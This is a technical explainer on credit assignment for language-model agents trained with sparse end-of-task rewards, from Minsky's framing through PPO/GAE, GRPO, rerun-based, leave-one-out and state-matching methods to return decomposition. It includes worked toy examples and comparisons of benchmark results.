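# Credit assignment for agents trained on long tasks with sparse rewards

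## One late reward for many earlier actions

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in later attempts. In many of the tasks that language-model agents now work on, the reward arrives only once, at the end. An agent repairing a software bug may read files, search, edit and run commands for fifty turns before a test suite returns pass or fail. A few of those turns probably decided the result and the rest made little difference, but a single pass or fail doesn't show which turns mattered. The credit assignment problem is to find out which actions the result depended on.

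Marvin Minsky posed the problem of assigning credit in 1961, with game-playing programs in mind. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, and either result follows from a vast number of internal decisions. Behavioural psychologists had already met the same difficulty, which they called the "distal reward problem". *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) traces that term to Hull's work of 1943. The problem had its present name by the time of Richard Sutton's 1984 thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*.

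### States, actions and values

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formalism in full. At each step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything about the environment that affects what happens next. The agent's observation is often only part of the state. For example, a web agent sees the page on the screen but not the server's database. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward $r_t$ may follow. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which has to use the history of the attempt so far because observations usually leave out part of the state. A trajectory is the full record of the observations, actions and final result of one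 attempt.

An action can be defined at different scales. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes two. When a model writes a single solution to a maths problem, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. When a model works with tools, the action is its whole response in one turn, where a turn consists of that response and the environment's reply. The response may run to hundreds of tokens and end in a single atomic action, the smallest act the agent chooses as a unit in its environment, such as a click or one tool call.

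The return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the attempt:

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k .$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a success at turn 100 adds only 0.6% of its value to the return at turn 1, which is a problem if turn 1 was the turn that mattered. Schulman and colleagues treat the discount purely as a way to reduce noise. It discards effects delayed by much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which introduces an error however good the other estimates are. When the reward is sparse, meaning it comes rarely and usually only at the end, the simplest choice is $\gamma = 1$, which gives every step of an attempt the same return.

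Two averages complete the vocabulary. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the current policy continues. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then continues with the policy. Their difference is the advantage:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

It measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in the same state. (Most papers write it as $A$, which would clash with the name of a tool below.)

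### Two tools and a format

A small task illustrates these quantities. At turn 1 the agent picks either the right tool, A, or the wrong tool, B, each with probability 1/2. At turn 2 it picks one of two output formats, and this choice has no effect. At turn 3 the attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent picked A and 0.1 if it picked B. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there is no other reward.

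The value at the start is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$. Picking A raises the expected return to 0.8, an advantage of $+0.35$, and picking B lowers it to 0.1, an advantage of $-0.35$. The choice of format doesn't change the expected return, which stays at 0.8 after A and 0.1 after B, so both formats have an advantage of 0. These numbers follow from how the task is built, but in a real task nobody knows them. What an estimate of credit can establish there depends on whether it is based on rerunning the task or only on prediction.

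### From credit to a changed policy

Policy gradient methods use credit directly. They adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy in the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_t \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big),$$

where the gradient term is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more probable and $\Psi_t$ is the credit for that action. Positive credit makes the action more probable, negative credit makes it less so, and the size of the push is proportional to the size of the credit. Schulman and colleagues list several quantities that can fill the place of $\Psi_t$, among them the total reward, the reward minus a baseline, and the advantage. All three give the same direction on average. The advantage comes close to the lowest possible variance, so fewer attempts are enough to see the direction through the noise.

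We can check this by hand in the two-tool task. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per tool and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. When the two tools are equally likely and the step size is 1, picking A with credit $c$ raises A's score by $c/2$ and lowers B's by the same amount. Picking B with credit $c$ does the reverse. The table gives the resulting change in A's score for each kind of attempt.

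| Attempt | Probability | Credit = return | Credit = return − 0.45 | Credit = true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | 0.40 | +0.500 | +0.275 | +0.175 |
| A, failure | 0.10 | 0 | −0.225 | +0.175 |
| B, success | 0.05 | −0.500 | −0.275 | +0.175 |
| B, failure | 0.45 | 0 | +0.225 | +0.175 |
| Average | | +0.175 | +0.175 | +0.175 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0 |

The average update is the same in every column, and an update of that size raises the probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.59. The columns differ in the updates from single attempts. With the raw return as credit, a lucky success with B produces a large update in the wrong direction, and more than half of all attempts produce no update. Subtracting the starting value helps. With the true advantage as credit, every attempt produces the same correct update, including those in which luck at turn 3 went against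 the tool. The practical difficulty is approximating the true advantage without knowing the probabilities.

### PPO and its learned critic

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, has long been the workhorse for training language models on human preferences. It estimates the advantage with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the value $V$ of each state. The raw material is the change in predicted value across one step, plus any reward on that step:

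$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues put forward, adds up these changes from step $t$ onwards with shrinking weights:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Suppose an attempt picks A and succeeds, and the critic's predictions are exactly right. The tool choice raises the predicted value from 0.45 to 0.8, so $\delta_1 = 0.35$. The format changes nothing, so $\delta_2 = 0$. The success brings a reward of 1 where the critic predicted 0.8, so $\delta_3 = 0.2$. With $\lambda = 0$, the credit for the tool choice is $0.35$, its true advantage. With $\lambda = 1$, the credit is the sum of all three terms, $0.55$, which equals the return minus the starting value. If the same attempt had failed, $\delta_3$ would have been $-0.8$ and the credit with $\lambda = 1$ would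 have been $-0.45$. A low $\lambda$ reduces the effect of luck in turn 3 on the credit for turn 1.

How well this works depends on how accurate the critic is. An untrained critic that outputs 0.45 for every state gives $\delta_1 = 0$, so with $\lambda = 0$ the tool choice gets no credit, however many attempts the agent makes. At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is noisy but free of this error. Schulman and colleagues regard such bias as worse than noise, because more data averages noise away, whereas a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 balance bias against noise.

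PPO then uses the estimated advantages in a cautious update. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of action $a_t$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\,\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t\big).$$

Once an action with positive credit has become more probable by the factor $1+\varepsilon$, raising its probability further gains nothing. Likewise, lowering the probability of an action with negative credit gains nothing past a corresponding limit. This clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch of data, but it doesn't affect which actions get the credit.

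### GRPO and its single score

For large language models the critic is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), points out that the critic is typically another model of about the same size as the policy. It is also hard to train: the reward usually lands on the last token only, while the critic has to be accurate at every token. GRPO drops it. For each task the current policy makes a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and every token $t$ of attempt $i$ gets the same score:

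$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

GRPO uses the group average as its baseline. The rest resembles PPO, with the same clipped objective and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves one full set of model weights in memory, but practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt because each attempt is scored only against the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question. The rewards are often ones and zeros from an automatic checker, which is how *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) presents the method.

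Suppose the agent in the two-tool task makes a group of four attempts, with outcomes A success, A failure, B success and B failure. The rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so the scores are $+1, -1, +1, -1$. Each tool gets $+1$ once and $-1$ once, so the updates cancel exactly and the agent learns nothing from the group about which tool to use, although A is eight times as likely to succeed.

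The agent may still learn something false about the format from the group. If it picks formats by coin flip, then one time in eight both successes will share one format and both failures the other. GRPO then makes the format the successes used more probable, even though the match was a coincidence.

This group is unrepresentative, since the probability of drawing one attempt of each kind is only about 2%. Two A successes with two B failures are much more likely, at about 19%, and in that group both A attempts score $+1$ and both B attempts score $-1$. Over a very large group, the average score approaches $+0.70$ for attempts with A and $-0.70$ for attempts with B, which is the true advantage divided by the standard deviation of the reward. The average for either format approaches 0. The broadcast score is therefore right about the tool on average, but it takes many attempts for that average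 to emerge.

### Longer tasks

Three turns are very few. Zhang's survey gives typical sizes for the tasks on which researchers train and test language models.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition-style maths (MATH) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| Hard competition maths (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Text-based household tasks and simulated shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
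| Work on realistic websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairs to real software projects (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

For each task in these rows, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score. If a software repair fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same negative score as dozens of sensible actions after it.

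This gets noisier as tasks grow because each additional action that had no effect on the result still receives the full score, which moves the policy in a direction determined by coincidence. Suppose the two-tool task had twenty irrelevant two-way choices instead of one. In a group of four attempts with mixed results, each choice has a one-in-eight chance of lining up perfectly with success, and the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 93%. With eight attempts, the chance for each choice falls to 1 in 128. But extra attempts are hardest to obtain on long tasks. The update to the choice that matters also gets noisier, because its score reflects the luck and mistakes of every other turn. Schulman and colleagues attribute the growth of variance with the horizon to this confounding of an action's effect with those of past and future actions.

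The noise may grow at a different rate in real tasks, because the twenty choices in the example are independent coin flips and real actions are seldom independent. Zhang writes that the variance depends on how the gradient terms of different actions vary together, on the baseline and on the distribution of trajectories, and that it follows no "universal horizon-only multiplier". Length in tokens also does not determine whether a single score is enough. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards, averages about 23,000 tokens per answer on AIME problems, so outcome-only training has produced strong reasoning at that length. Zhang reports worse results for agents. In one study, RAGEN, agents with sparse end-of-task feedback fell into an "echo trap" of repetitive, safe behaviour. Zhang takes this as evidence of one way training can fail, not as a law about long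 tasks.

### When nothing succeeds

A group of attempts changes the policy only if some succeed and others fail. If all four attempts in a group fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every score is 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) In the two-tool task, about 13% of groups of four have identical rewards, but on a hard task nearly all may. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only about 6% of groups of 64 will contain a success.

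Better credit assignment cannot fix this, because a record of nothing but failures contains no difference in outcome to attribute to any action. The agent needs exploration to reach a first success. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* describes exploration as discovering useful experience and credit assignment as making use of it once discovered. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a standard test in which the agent must pick up a key, later open a door with it, and only then find a reward. The agent first does all this by chance, through exploration, and then needs credit assignment to learn that picking up the key mattered. Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to a task's own, can affect both, because a reward for picking up the key would give the agent something to learn from before it ever opened the door.

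In practice, both failures show up as a success rate that stays near zero. An agent that picks tool A only 1% of the time will include it in about 4% of its groups of four, so its failure to improve is little evidence of how well its training method assigns credit. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest checking whether the collected experience already contains enough successful trajectories. If it does and the policy still doesn't improve, the problem is credit assignment. They consider it an open question how many successes are enough. Several common algorithms, including PPO, often struggle to learn from a handful of isolated successes, and replaying those successes more often has led to large improvements.

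## What it means for an action to deserve credit

In the two-tool task, picking tool A has an advantage of +0.35, yet picking A instead of B raises the chance of success by 0.70. Both numbers are right. The +0.35 compares A with the policy's average choice, and the 0.70 compares it with B. Credit is always a comparison of this kind: the expected return after one action, minus the expected return after a stated alternative, from the same state and with the same policy carrying on afterwards. In symbols,

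$$C(a, a') = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

If the alternative is a fresh draw from the policy, the contrast averages out to the advantage.

The credit an action deserves also depends on how the attempt continues. Suppose the task let the agent swap tools at turn 2, and the agent learned to do so whenever it held B. Picking B at turn 1 would then barely affect the result, and the credit for A would shrink towards 0. Zhang therefore asks anyone making a claim about credit to specify the alternative, the later policy, the time limit, the checker that scores the result and the handling of randomness, because changing any of them changes the quantity being measured.

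Credit differs from a change in predicted success, although the two are easy to confuse. An agent that opens a test log and sees that every test passed should become more confident of success, but the tests would have passed whether or not it looked. Credit also differs from how sensible a step seems to a human or model judge. In the two-tool task, a judge might well prefer one of the two formats, even though the choice between them doesn't affect the outcome.

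### Luck, missing information and looking first

When an attempt picks B and succeeds, its return is 1. The credit for B compared with A is still $0.1 - 0.8 = -0.70$, because credit compares expected returns and this attempt was lucky. We can detect that luck only by averaging over many attempts from the same state, not from a single outcome.

Missing information can make a good decision look bad. Suppose a file is on server 1 with probability 0.9 and on server 2 otherwise. The agent knows these odds, may open only one server, and opens server 1, but the file is on server 2. Opening server 1 has a contrast of $-1$ against opening server 2 given where the file was, but $0.9 - 0.1 = +0.8$ given what the agent knew. Zhang distinguishes such information gaps from decision errors, where the agent had enough information and chose badly, and notes that most current methods don't explicitly separate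 the two.

Training should aim for a credit of +0.8, because the policy cannot see where the file is when it acts. Scoring each attempt using the file's actual location gives the same credit on average: $0.9 \times (+1) + 0.1 \times (-1) = +0.8$. This works only if the agent's choice was unrelated to the file's location.

Suppose the agent can read an index before it opens a server. Reading the index brings no reward and no visible progress. If the agent then opens the server that the index names, it always succeeds, whereas opening server 1 immediately succeeds with probability 0.9, so reading the index deserves a credit of +0.1. If the later policy ignores the index and opens server 1, reading it deserves 0. An agent may therefore get no credit for reading the index until it has learned to use the information, and by then it may have stopped reading it. Discounting can make the credit negative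 even when the agent uses the index. With $\gamma = 0.85$, the extra turn reduces the value of reading the index first to 0.85, below the 0.90 for opening server 1 immediately.

### When the data determine credit

Zhang's survey contains two propositions about whether data can determine the contrast in return between an action and an alternative. One covers reruns from the exact state the system was in before the action, including its hidden parts. If the action and the alternative are each run from that state with the same later policy, time limit, checker and treatment of randomness, the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of the contrast. Using the same random seeds for both may reduce the noise, but it doesn't change what the difference estimates.

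Recorded attempts can replace reruns if two further conditions hold. First, among cases with the same recorded state, the agent's choice of action must be unrelated to how well each action would have turned out. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Second, each action must have had some chance of being chosen in that state, which they call positivity.

The other proposition is that a record of text, actions and outcomes can leave even the sign of the credit undetermined. Zhang proves this with a hidden coin flip that fixes the action. The same problem can arise on a web page with a banner that is blue half the time and green the other half. The agent sees the banner in a screenshot, presses the left button when it is blue and the right button when it is green, and always succeeds. The log keeps the text and the clicks but not the screenshots, so two different worlds would produce exactly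 the same log.

| Banner (missing from the log) | Button pressed | Result | Other button, world 1 | Other button, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Left | Success | Failure | Success |
| Green | Right | Success | Success | Failure |

In world 1 the left button always works and the right one works half the time, so pressing left deserves +0.5 compared with pressing right, whereas in world 2 it deserves −0.5. Since the logs are identical, no estimator can distinguish the two worlds, even with unlimited data. Saving the screenshots wouldn't distinguish them either, because the agent never presses right under a blue banner, so positivity fails. The only remedy is to press the other button and observe the result.

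The example works because the action depends on something that the log omits. An agent in training normally draws its action at random, with probabilities that depend only on its own input. If the log holds that whole input, every turn is a small randomized experiment, so a hidden fact about a server cannot bias the comparison. The problem returns when a method compares steps using only part of the policy's input, such as the current page alone when the agent also remembered earlier pages.

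From the two propositions Zhang derives four grades of evidence.

| Grade | What the credit rests on |
|---|---|
| Restored-interventional | Actual runs of both actions from the restored state |
| Observational-causal | Recorded attempts, if exchangeability and positivity hold |
| Model-relative counterfactual | A model's account of what another action would have led to |
| Predictive or proxy | A score that tends to accompany success, such as a critic's prediction or a judge's mark |

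A method of any grade may still train a good agent, but its grade limits what we can claim about whether a particular action caused a particular result.

### Rerunning from a saved point

VinePPO, a method that Kazemnejad and colleagues developed for mathematical reasoning, replaces PPO's critic with reruns. At point $t$ of a recorded solution, with text $h_t$ so far, the policy writes $K$ fresh endings, and the average of their rewards estimates the value:

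$$\widehat V(h_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}.$$

Zhang calculates the credit as $R - \widehat V(h_t)$, the recorded attempt's reward minus this estimate, and reports that the method improved on its PPO baselines on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets. Using reruns avoids the errors of a learned critic, but the recorded reward still depends on chance events after $t$. Comparing the estimates just before and just after a step also averages out that luck.

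With $K = 8$ reruns per turn, rerunning from every turn of one 50-turn attempt takes 400 partial runs, about as much work as 200 full attempts. Detecting small effects takes even more reruns. If two actions lead to success 50% and 55% of the time, each needs about 800 reruns before the gap is twice its standard error. A fair comparison would therefore give ordinary GRPO the same amount of compute.

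Rerunning an agent from an earlier step also requires an environment that supports snapshots, because an agent that has sent an email or edited a live database cannot return to its earlier state by rereading a transcript. A saved maths solution is easier to rerun because it is only text, but Zhang cites work by Matteson in which feeding the text back in, instead of resuming the original computation, added noise to the credit of single tokens. Zhang recommends measuring that noise by repeating nominally identical reruns.

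An earlier state is easy to restore when a team of language models communicates only through shared text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that the transcript contains everything the later members will read, so returning to an earlier line restores the full state. Their method, C3, returns to the point where one member wrote a message and samples several alternative messages from the same policy. It then runs the rest of the team to the end several times after each alternative. The credit of a message is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives. This estimate is unbiased if the transcript holds everything that affects what follows, or if the system redraws any random component. That guarantee no longer holds when there is hidden state, such as a live website.

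Chen and colleagues compared the estimates with a reference that used 16 reruns per message. In a team of two solving maths problems, C3 with 4 reruns per message ranked the alternatives with a correlation of 0.69 to the reference. The correlation between two such references is only 0.73, so C3 had little room to improve. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29, which suggests that a critic can rank the alternatives at a single decision poorly even with plenty of training data.

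The noise follows a simple rule. With $B$ reruns spread evenly over $n$ alternatives, and variance $\sigma^2$ in the reward after a given message, the variance of each credit estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}.$$

When sixteen reruns are split among four alternatives, each with a 50% chance of success, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.29. The formula doesn't include the number of team members, but a fixed budget of reruns must be divided among all their decisions. Eight reruns can't cover two alternatives for each of five decisions. In training, C3 beat MAGRPO, a multi-agent form of GRPO, by 8.28 points on the MATH500 benchmark. All these tests used workflows with at most ten decisions.

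### Leaving a step or an agent out

It takes less computation to estimate what would have happened without a contribution at all. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a pair of agents in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer alone. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the Solver's solo reward, so the Thinker earns nothing if the Solver would have succeeded anyway. Without the Solver there is no answer to score, so its credit is instead a blend of the team and solo results.

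With GRPO as the optimizer, CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Results on other benchmarks were uneven. On the AMC23 competition problems, one model dropped from 57.5% to 45.0% while two others gained 10 points. CCPO also used more runs than the shared-reward baseline.

Removing a Thinker measures the value of having one at all, rather than the value of the particular message it wrote. Chen and colleagues prove that removal shifts the credit of every possible message at that decision by the same amount, and that more reruns don't reduce the shift. The ranking of messages at one decision therefore stays the same, but comparisons between decisions or between agents can be wrong.

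When the environment can't be rerun, a language model can read the completed attempt, replace one turn with a default action, and estimate how things would have gone. Zhang describes C3 and CCPO this way, although both papers actually run the alternative. The estimate requires no environment time, but it depends on the default action and the model used. Zhang classes such estimates as model-relative unless someone checks a sample of them against real restored runs. Hindsight-ratio methods, which compare an action's probability before and after the outcome is known, also work backwards from the result.

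Leaving members out one at a time can also produce credits that don't add up to the team's total, a problem that Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, address. Suppose a Solver alone has a success rate of 0.6, a Thinker alone never succeeds, and the two together reach 0.8. Removing the Thinker lowers the success rate by 0.2 and removing the Solver lowers it by 0.8, so the credits add up to 1.0, more than the team's 0.8. The Shapley value averages each member's added contribution over every order in which the members could join. The Thinker adds 0 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so it gets 0.1. The Solver adds 0.6 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so it gets 0.7. These credits sum to 0.8. Shapley values also give equal shares to members who contribute equally and 0 to members who add nothing to any combination.

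With $n$ steps there are $2^n$ combinations to evaluate, over a quadrillion for a 50-turn attempt, so practical methods sample them. Zhang describes SCAR, which applies Shapley values to segments of a reasoning chain, and SHARP, which applies them across agents and reports average gains of 14.1% over its multi-agent baselines. For an agent's turns, some combinations may be impossible, such as an attempt that includes the turn that edited a file but not the turn that opened it. The advantage of a turn avoids this problem because it only compares actions from a state the agent actually reached.

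### Matching attempts at the same state

The attempts in a GRPO group often pass through the same states. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences in place of reruns. Their method, GiGPO, finds every visit to an identical state across the group's attempts, including repeat visits within one attempt, and compares what followed. For a visit at step $t$ of attempt $i$ with discounted return $Z_{i,t}$, the step credit is

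$$\mathrm{Adv}^{S}_{i,t} = \frac{Z_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}(Z)}{F},$$

where the mean runs over all visits to that state and $F$ is either their standard deviation or 1. GiGPO adds this to the GRPO score of the whole attempt, $\mathrm{Adv}^{E}_i$:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{i,t} = \mathrm{Adv}^{E}_i + \omega\, \mathrm{Adv}^{S}_{i,t},$$

with $\omega = 1$ in the experiments.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results in the simulated shop WebShop. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item, which is the wrong one, then goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. In another, it clicks through to the next page of results and fails. All three clicks started from the same page. The click on the first item gets the most credit and the next-page click gets the least. The click on the second item falls between them because it led to success only after a detour, so the discount shrinks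 its return.

Matching on a state removes the effect of what happened before it from the credit, but not the effect of what happens after. In the two-tool task, GiGPO compares formats after turn 1 only among attempts that hold the same tool. The luck or skill of the tool choice therefore no longer affects the credit for the format, but the luck at turn 3 still does. At the first turn, all attempts share one state, so the step credit without discounting is the same as the GRPO score.

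GiGPO depends on states recurring. In the household chores of ALFWorld, over 65% of the distinct states recurred, partly because untrained agents go in loops. If no state recurs, the step credit is 0 and GiGPO becomes GRPO. Grouping and scoring took about half a second of a 363-second training iteration. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, success rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 90.8% under GiGPO on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop.

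The matching is weaker evidence about causes than a rerun. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GiGPO matches only the current observation, so it can group visits with different histories. An agent that remembers finding the right product two pages ago may both click differently and succeed more often from the same page, so its memory can confound the comparison just as the missing screenshot did in the banner example.

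### Few samples per action

Even with perfect matching, each action at a state may be judged on only one or two returns. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld state that eight attempts passed through. Seven took the same action, and six of them succeeded. The other attempt took a rare action and also succeeded. Ignoring discounting, GiGPO's formula with standard-deviation normalization gives each success +0.38 and the failure −2.65, so the common action averages −0.05 and the rare one gets +0.38. Even if the rare action works only half the time, a single try has a 50% chance of producing this result.

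Training makes such lopsided groups more frequent. As the policy improves, it settles on one action in most states and tries others only occasionally. The share of states where at least one action had repeated samples, while others might have only one, grew from 9% to 28%. The ECPO method, which the same paper introduces, treats different wordings of one act as the same action and pulls each action's average return $\bar Z_a$ towards the state's overall average $\bar Z$:

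$$\tilde Z_a = \frac{n_a \bar Z_a + \kappa \bar Z}{n_a + \kappa},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of samples and $\kappa = 2$. In the example, the rare action's estimate drops from 1.00 to 0.92. ECPO next divides by the spread of the adjusted estimates, and because that spread is now tiny, the rare action's credit comes out at +1.34, higher than under GiGPO. A further step prevents the damage. ECPO multiplies the credit by the share of the variance in returns that lies between actions, with a small adjustment for sample size. Here that share is 1/49, since nearly all the variation occurs among attempts that took the common action. The final credit is +0.03.

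In ablations with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each correction alone raised ALFWorld success from 87.5% to just under 90%, and the two together raised it to 92.7%. The pull towards the average helped by itself, which is a little surprising given the arithmetic above. It may have helped because every attempt that took the same action now shared one estimate. With ECPO, success fell from 91.7% to 81.7% on one of the six kinds of chore, placing two objects.

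Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, derive a similar weight from a stated goal. They look for the factor $w$ that brings GiGPO's step credit, before any division by the standard deviation, as close as possible to the true advantage in mean squared error. The best factor is the average product of estimate and truth divided by the average square of the estimate. If the returns in a group are independent, this simplifies to

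$$w(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a\, Q(s,a)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid s)},$$

the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains. For the tool choice in the two-tool task, it is $0.1225 / 0.2475 = 0.49$. For the format it is 0, which is exactly right.

Two examples from real training groups show the difference. In the first, two WebShop attempts made the same correct click on a product's flavour, but one finished in 8 steps and the other wandered before succeeding in 23. Because of the discount, GiGPO gave the click +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. AdaStep gave it +1.07 and +0.35. In the second example, an agent had to put a cooled pot on a stove but washed the pot instead of cooling it. One of four attempts recovered and succeeded, and GiGPO gave the washing +4.13 in that attempt. AdaStep reduced this to +0.86, which is still positive credit for a useless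 action.

Estimating $w$ takes at least two returns for every action in the group, and small groups bias the estimate upwards. With four returns split evenly between two actions that make no difference, the estimated share averages one third when it should be 0. When an action has only one return, AdaStep keeps the full step credit. It would therefore leave the credit for the rare success in the eight-attempt example uncorrected, whereas ECPO removes nearly all of it. When Wang and colleagues instead dropped the step credit in all groups without an estimate, ALFWorld success fell from 97.6% to 92.2%. Most of the step credit in those groups was evidently useful, even if it is misleading in some lopsided groups.

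GACA, the method of the *Granularity-Adaptive* paper, sets its weights without looking at the returns. It measures how surprising each response was to the model that wrote it, as the average negative log-probability per token, and divides by the average over the attempt to get a score $c_t$. The credit is then a mixture:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathrm{Adv}^{E} + \lambda_t\,\mathrm{Adv}^{S}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1).$$

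The reasoning is that a model writes surprising responses in states where its choice of action varies, and that the choice may matter more there. A check on 64 states supported the first part, with two fresh responses leading to different actions 17.9% of the time in the higher-scoring states and 10.4% in the lower-scoring ones. It is still an assumption that those actions also differ in value.

The table gives success rates in per cent for the Qwen2.5 models that these papers have in common.

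| Method and origin of the figures | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Feng and colleagues | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, same source, better variant | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| GiGPO, as reported with ECPO | 87.5 | 90.8 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
| ECPO | 92.7 | 91.9 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| GiGPO, as reported with AdaStep | – | 92.7 | – | 77.6 |
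| AdaStep | – | 97.7 | – | 82.4 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

Only comparisons within a single paper give much evidence about credit, because setups differ between papers. AdaStep's WebShop agents had 30 steps per attempt, while GACA's had 15. The GACA paper also quotes a later run of plain GiGPO by He and colleagues, which used an updated training framework and a memory of four past steps. It reached 93.3% and 95.6% on ALFWorld, beating ECPO at both model sizes even though plain GiGPO has no correction for small samples. AdaStep's gains of about 5 points at 7B are more convincing because it reran GiGPO itself, whereas GACA took its outside baselines from other papers.

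GACA's internal controls on ALFWorld are more informative because they share one training setup. Using only the whole-attempt score ($\lambda = 0$) gave 85.94% success, and using only the step credit ($\lambda = 1$) gave 84.60%. The best fixed mixture reached 93.05% and the adaptive one 96.88%. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt, which kept the same weights but attached them to the wrong steps, lowered success to 88.54%. A fixed weight of 0.75, close to GACA's average, reached 92.41%, so misplaced weights appear to be worse than uniform ones. The variation between training runs is unknown, because the reported averages cover three evaluations of a single trained model, at the checkpoint that scored best in validation.

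## Dividing the final reward among the steps

Comparing actions from the same state requires rerunning the task from that state or reaching the state more than once, and many long tasks allow neither. Return decomposition needs neither. It trains a model to predict the final result from a partial trajectory and credits each step with the change in the prediction. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) developed the idea for tasks with long delays, where older methods are slow to carry the reward back to early steps.

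### How a late reward travels back

In one-step bootstrapping, the estimated value of a state moves towards the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta_t$ is the same one-step change that PPO takes from its critic. Suppose fifty states always follow one another and lead to a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and every value starting at 0. The first success raises only the value of the last state, because every earlier state still has a successor worth 0. The second success raises the last two. The first state stays at 0 until the fiftieth success, and it takes about 500 successes to reach half its correct value. The cost in this chain grows in proportion to the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates can even grow exponentially.

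Eligibility traces speed this up by updating many states at once. Each state has a trace $e(s)$ that rises by 1 when the agent visits it and shrinks by the factor $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. A surprise at step $t$ then changes every state in proportion to its trace:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s).$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, a reward at step 50 affects the first state's value estimate in a single update, but with a weight of only $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.6%. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes this decay, but then each estimate is updated toward the whole return, including all the randomness in later steps.

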